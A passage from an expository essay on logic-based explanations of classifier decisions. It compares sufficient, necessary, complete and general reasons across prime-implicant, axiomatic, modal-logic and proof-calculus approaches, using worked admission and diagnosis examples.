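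This order also fits existing tools. Marques-Silva shows how to pose both problems as questions about contradictory constraints. For Greg, we take the admissions rule and the statement "the applicant is rejected" as fixed, and his four characteristics as constraints that we may drop. These contradict each other because the rule admits him. The minimal sets of characteristics that produce a contradiction are (E, not-F) and (E, W), his sufficient reasons. The minimal sets whose removal ends the contradiction are {E} and {not-F, W}, his necessary reasons. Programs for finding such sets predate their use on classifiers, and they accept encodings with extra variables, so researchers don't have to compile the classifier first.

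Marques-Silva also denies that the minimal flipping sets are prime implicates. He means prime implicates of the model, and he is right about those. Greg's clause "not-F or W" is not an implicate of the admission formula, because the classifier admits Susan, who satisfies neither half. But it is a prime implicate of Greg's *complete reason*, as Darwiche and Ji proved. Marques-Silva objects that their result relies on compiling the model, which is often impractical for complex models. That is a fair objection to one way of computing explanations, but the complete reason is defined without compilation.

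The two theories are closer than either side suggests. Marques-Silva's test takes a set of features and returns "yes" or "no". Greg's complete reason takes an applicant and returns "yes" if the features she shares with Greg guarantee admission. These are the same function, since the second applies the test to the features the two applicants share. Anyone who has the test therefore has the complete reason, though not yet as a formula.

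Starting from sets has a clear advantage on large models, where a solver may find one reason even when compilation is infeasible. But Marques-Silva concedes that methods for finding unrestricted sufficient reasons for neural networks have shown "no observable improvements" since 2019. Both approaches can cover models that output a number, since Darwiche's theory applies to them if we treat all outputs close enough to the original as one class. Covering these models is therefore not an advantage of starting from sets, though Marques-Silva also gives it as a reason for preferring that order in his 2024 survey.

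The abstraction has advantages of its own. One short formula can replace a list of 1,024 sufficient reasons. It also lets us ask whether Susan satisfies Greg's reason, which is awkward to do with a list of sets. The advantage is clearest for features with more than two values, where the duality fails. Lara's general sufficient reasons are "diabetes and overweight" and "diabetes and blood type A or B". If we take one literal from each and join them with "or", as the duality suggests, we get the clause "overweight, or blood type A or B". Making her underweight with type AB violates that clause, but the answer is still "yes". The duality fails because general sufficient reasons lose some information in the general reason.

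Someone who starts from sets can repair this by also keeping Lara's third prime implicant, "diabetes, a weight that is not normal, and a blood type other than O". The three terms together yield her general necessary reasons. But the three terms joined by "or" are her general reason, so the repair reintroduces the abstraction.

### Starting from axioms

Another approach is to list properties, or axioms, that any good explanation method should have, and then prove which methods have them. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, do this for methods that give reasons for a class independently of any instance. Two of their axioms are incompatible, so no method can satisfy them all. One compatible group of axioms leads to sufficient reasons and the other to necessary reasons.

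In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) study methods that work from a sample of inputs. They find that two key axioms single out the methods whose explanations are sufficient, though not always minimal.

Axioms are useful because people can argue about them one at a time. But they give little support to the idea of a single core, since incompatible axioms lead to different families of explanation and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one family. An axiom can also have larger consequences than it first appears to. Ji and Darwiche note that one axiomatic study allows features with many values but includes a "feasibility" axiom that requires explanations to use simple literals. This axiom excludes the general reason from the start.

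### Starting from possibility and necessity

Liu and Lorini build their theory on *modal* logic, the logic of what must or could be the case. Their central operator, $[X]\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ is true of every instance that agrees with the actual one on the features in $X$. Its counterpart, $\langle X\rangle\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ is true of at least one such instance. For Greg, both of these are true:

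$$[\{E,W\}]\,\text{admitted}\qquad\qquad\langle\{E,G\}\rangle\,\neg\text{admitted}.$$

The first formula means that keeping his exam result and work experience guarantees admission. The second means that he could be rejected if we kept his exam result and GPA and changed the other two features. Liu and Lorini define sufficient and necessary reasons by adding minimality conditions. They define bias in the same language, without forming a complete reason.

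The same logic extends to questions that Darwiche's tutorial does not cover. One extension describes how changing the classifier's decisions on some instances affects other statements. Another describes a lender that cannot see every feature. In one example, a loan applicant forgets to state whether she has a job, and the lender can still conclude that it should accept her if she has one.

They also allow infinitely many features, which shows how much the usual results depend on a finite list. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when every feature is true and "no" when exactly one is false. For the instance with every feature true, any finite set of characteristics leaves some other feature free to change, so no finite set guarantees the "yes". The decision therefore has no sufficient reason, and no finite formula could serve as an instance abstraction.

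### Starting from proofs

Philosophers including Aristotle, Leibniz, Bolzano and Frege distinguished proofs that show *that* something is true from proofs that also show *why*. The logician Francesca Poggiolesi turned this idea into a system of rules in which the premises of each step are the reasons for its conclusion. A later calculus adapts her rules to classifiers.

The calculus treats unrealised possibilities in an unusual way. Suppose Jane has a niece because her sister has a daughter. Her brother has no daughter, but if he had one, that would also have been part of the explanation. The calculus records such facts separately, as *conditions*. For Greg, it breaks the admission formula into "E and not-F", "E and W" and "E and G". The first two are true of him and give his reasons, while the third is false and goes into the conditions. The full explanation is that he got in because of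 the first two, given that he did not have both the exam and a high GPA. Greg's complete reason omits this condition, although he might like to know that a high GPA would also have counted.

The sets of characteristics that the calculus yields are exactly the sufficient reasons. They include the combination of good credit and savings, which appears nowhere in the lender's rule. This is a surprising link between an old philosophical tradition and a recent theory of classifiers, though the match is partly by design. The procedure applies the rules in a prescribed order and deletes any set that contains another, so minimality comes from an added instruction and not from the idea of explanatory proof.

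The proofs also preserve information about the formula's structure that the final sets lose. The rules follow the formula as written, so two formulas for the same function can have different proofs and still yield the same sufficient reasons. If the formula mirrors how a model works, the proof preserves part of the mechanism.

### What the agreement supports

Prime implicants, abduction, modal logic and explanatory proof all lead to the same sets of characteristics. This is some evidence that sufficient reasons are a natural notion and not an accident of one research group's definitions. The first two routes are the best evidence because, according to Marques-Silva, they were independent. The later two are weaker evidence because Liu and Lorini set out to express existing notions in their logic, and whoever adapted Poggiolesi's rules knew which sets the rules had to produce.

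The routes agree more strongly on the guarantee than on minimality. All of them require a guarantee, but the 2024 axioms do not imply minimality, and the proof calculus adds it as a separate condition.

This support partly extends to the complete reason, because it and the sufficient reasons determine each other, so if one captures what led to the decision, the other does too. For the same reason, the agreement cannot show which of them should come first. It is even weaker evidence about the general reason, because Liu and Lorini's logic and the proof calculus both use yes/no features, for which the general and complete reasons are identical, so neither could distinguish the two.

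The case for the general reason must rest on what it lets us do, especially identify changes that are certain to flip a decision. This is a good reason to build a theory of guaranteed explanations around instance abstraction when features have finitely many values, but it falls well short of showing that every theory of explanation must have the same core.
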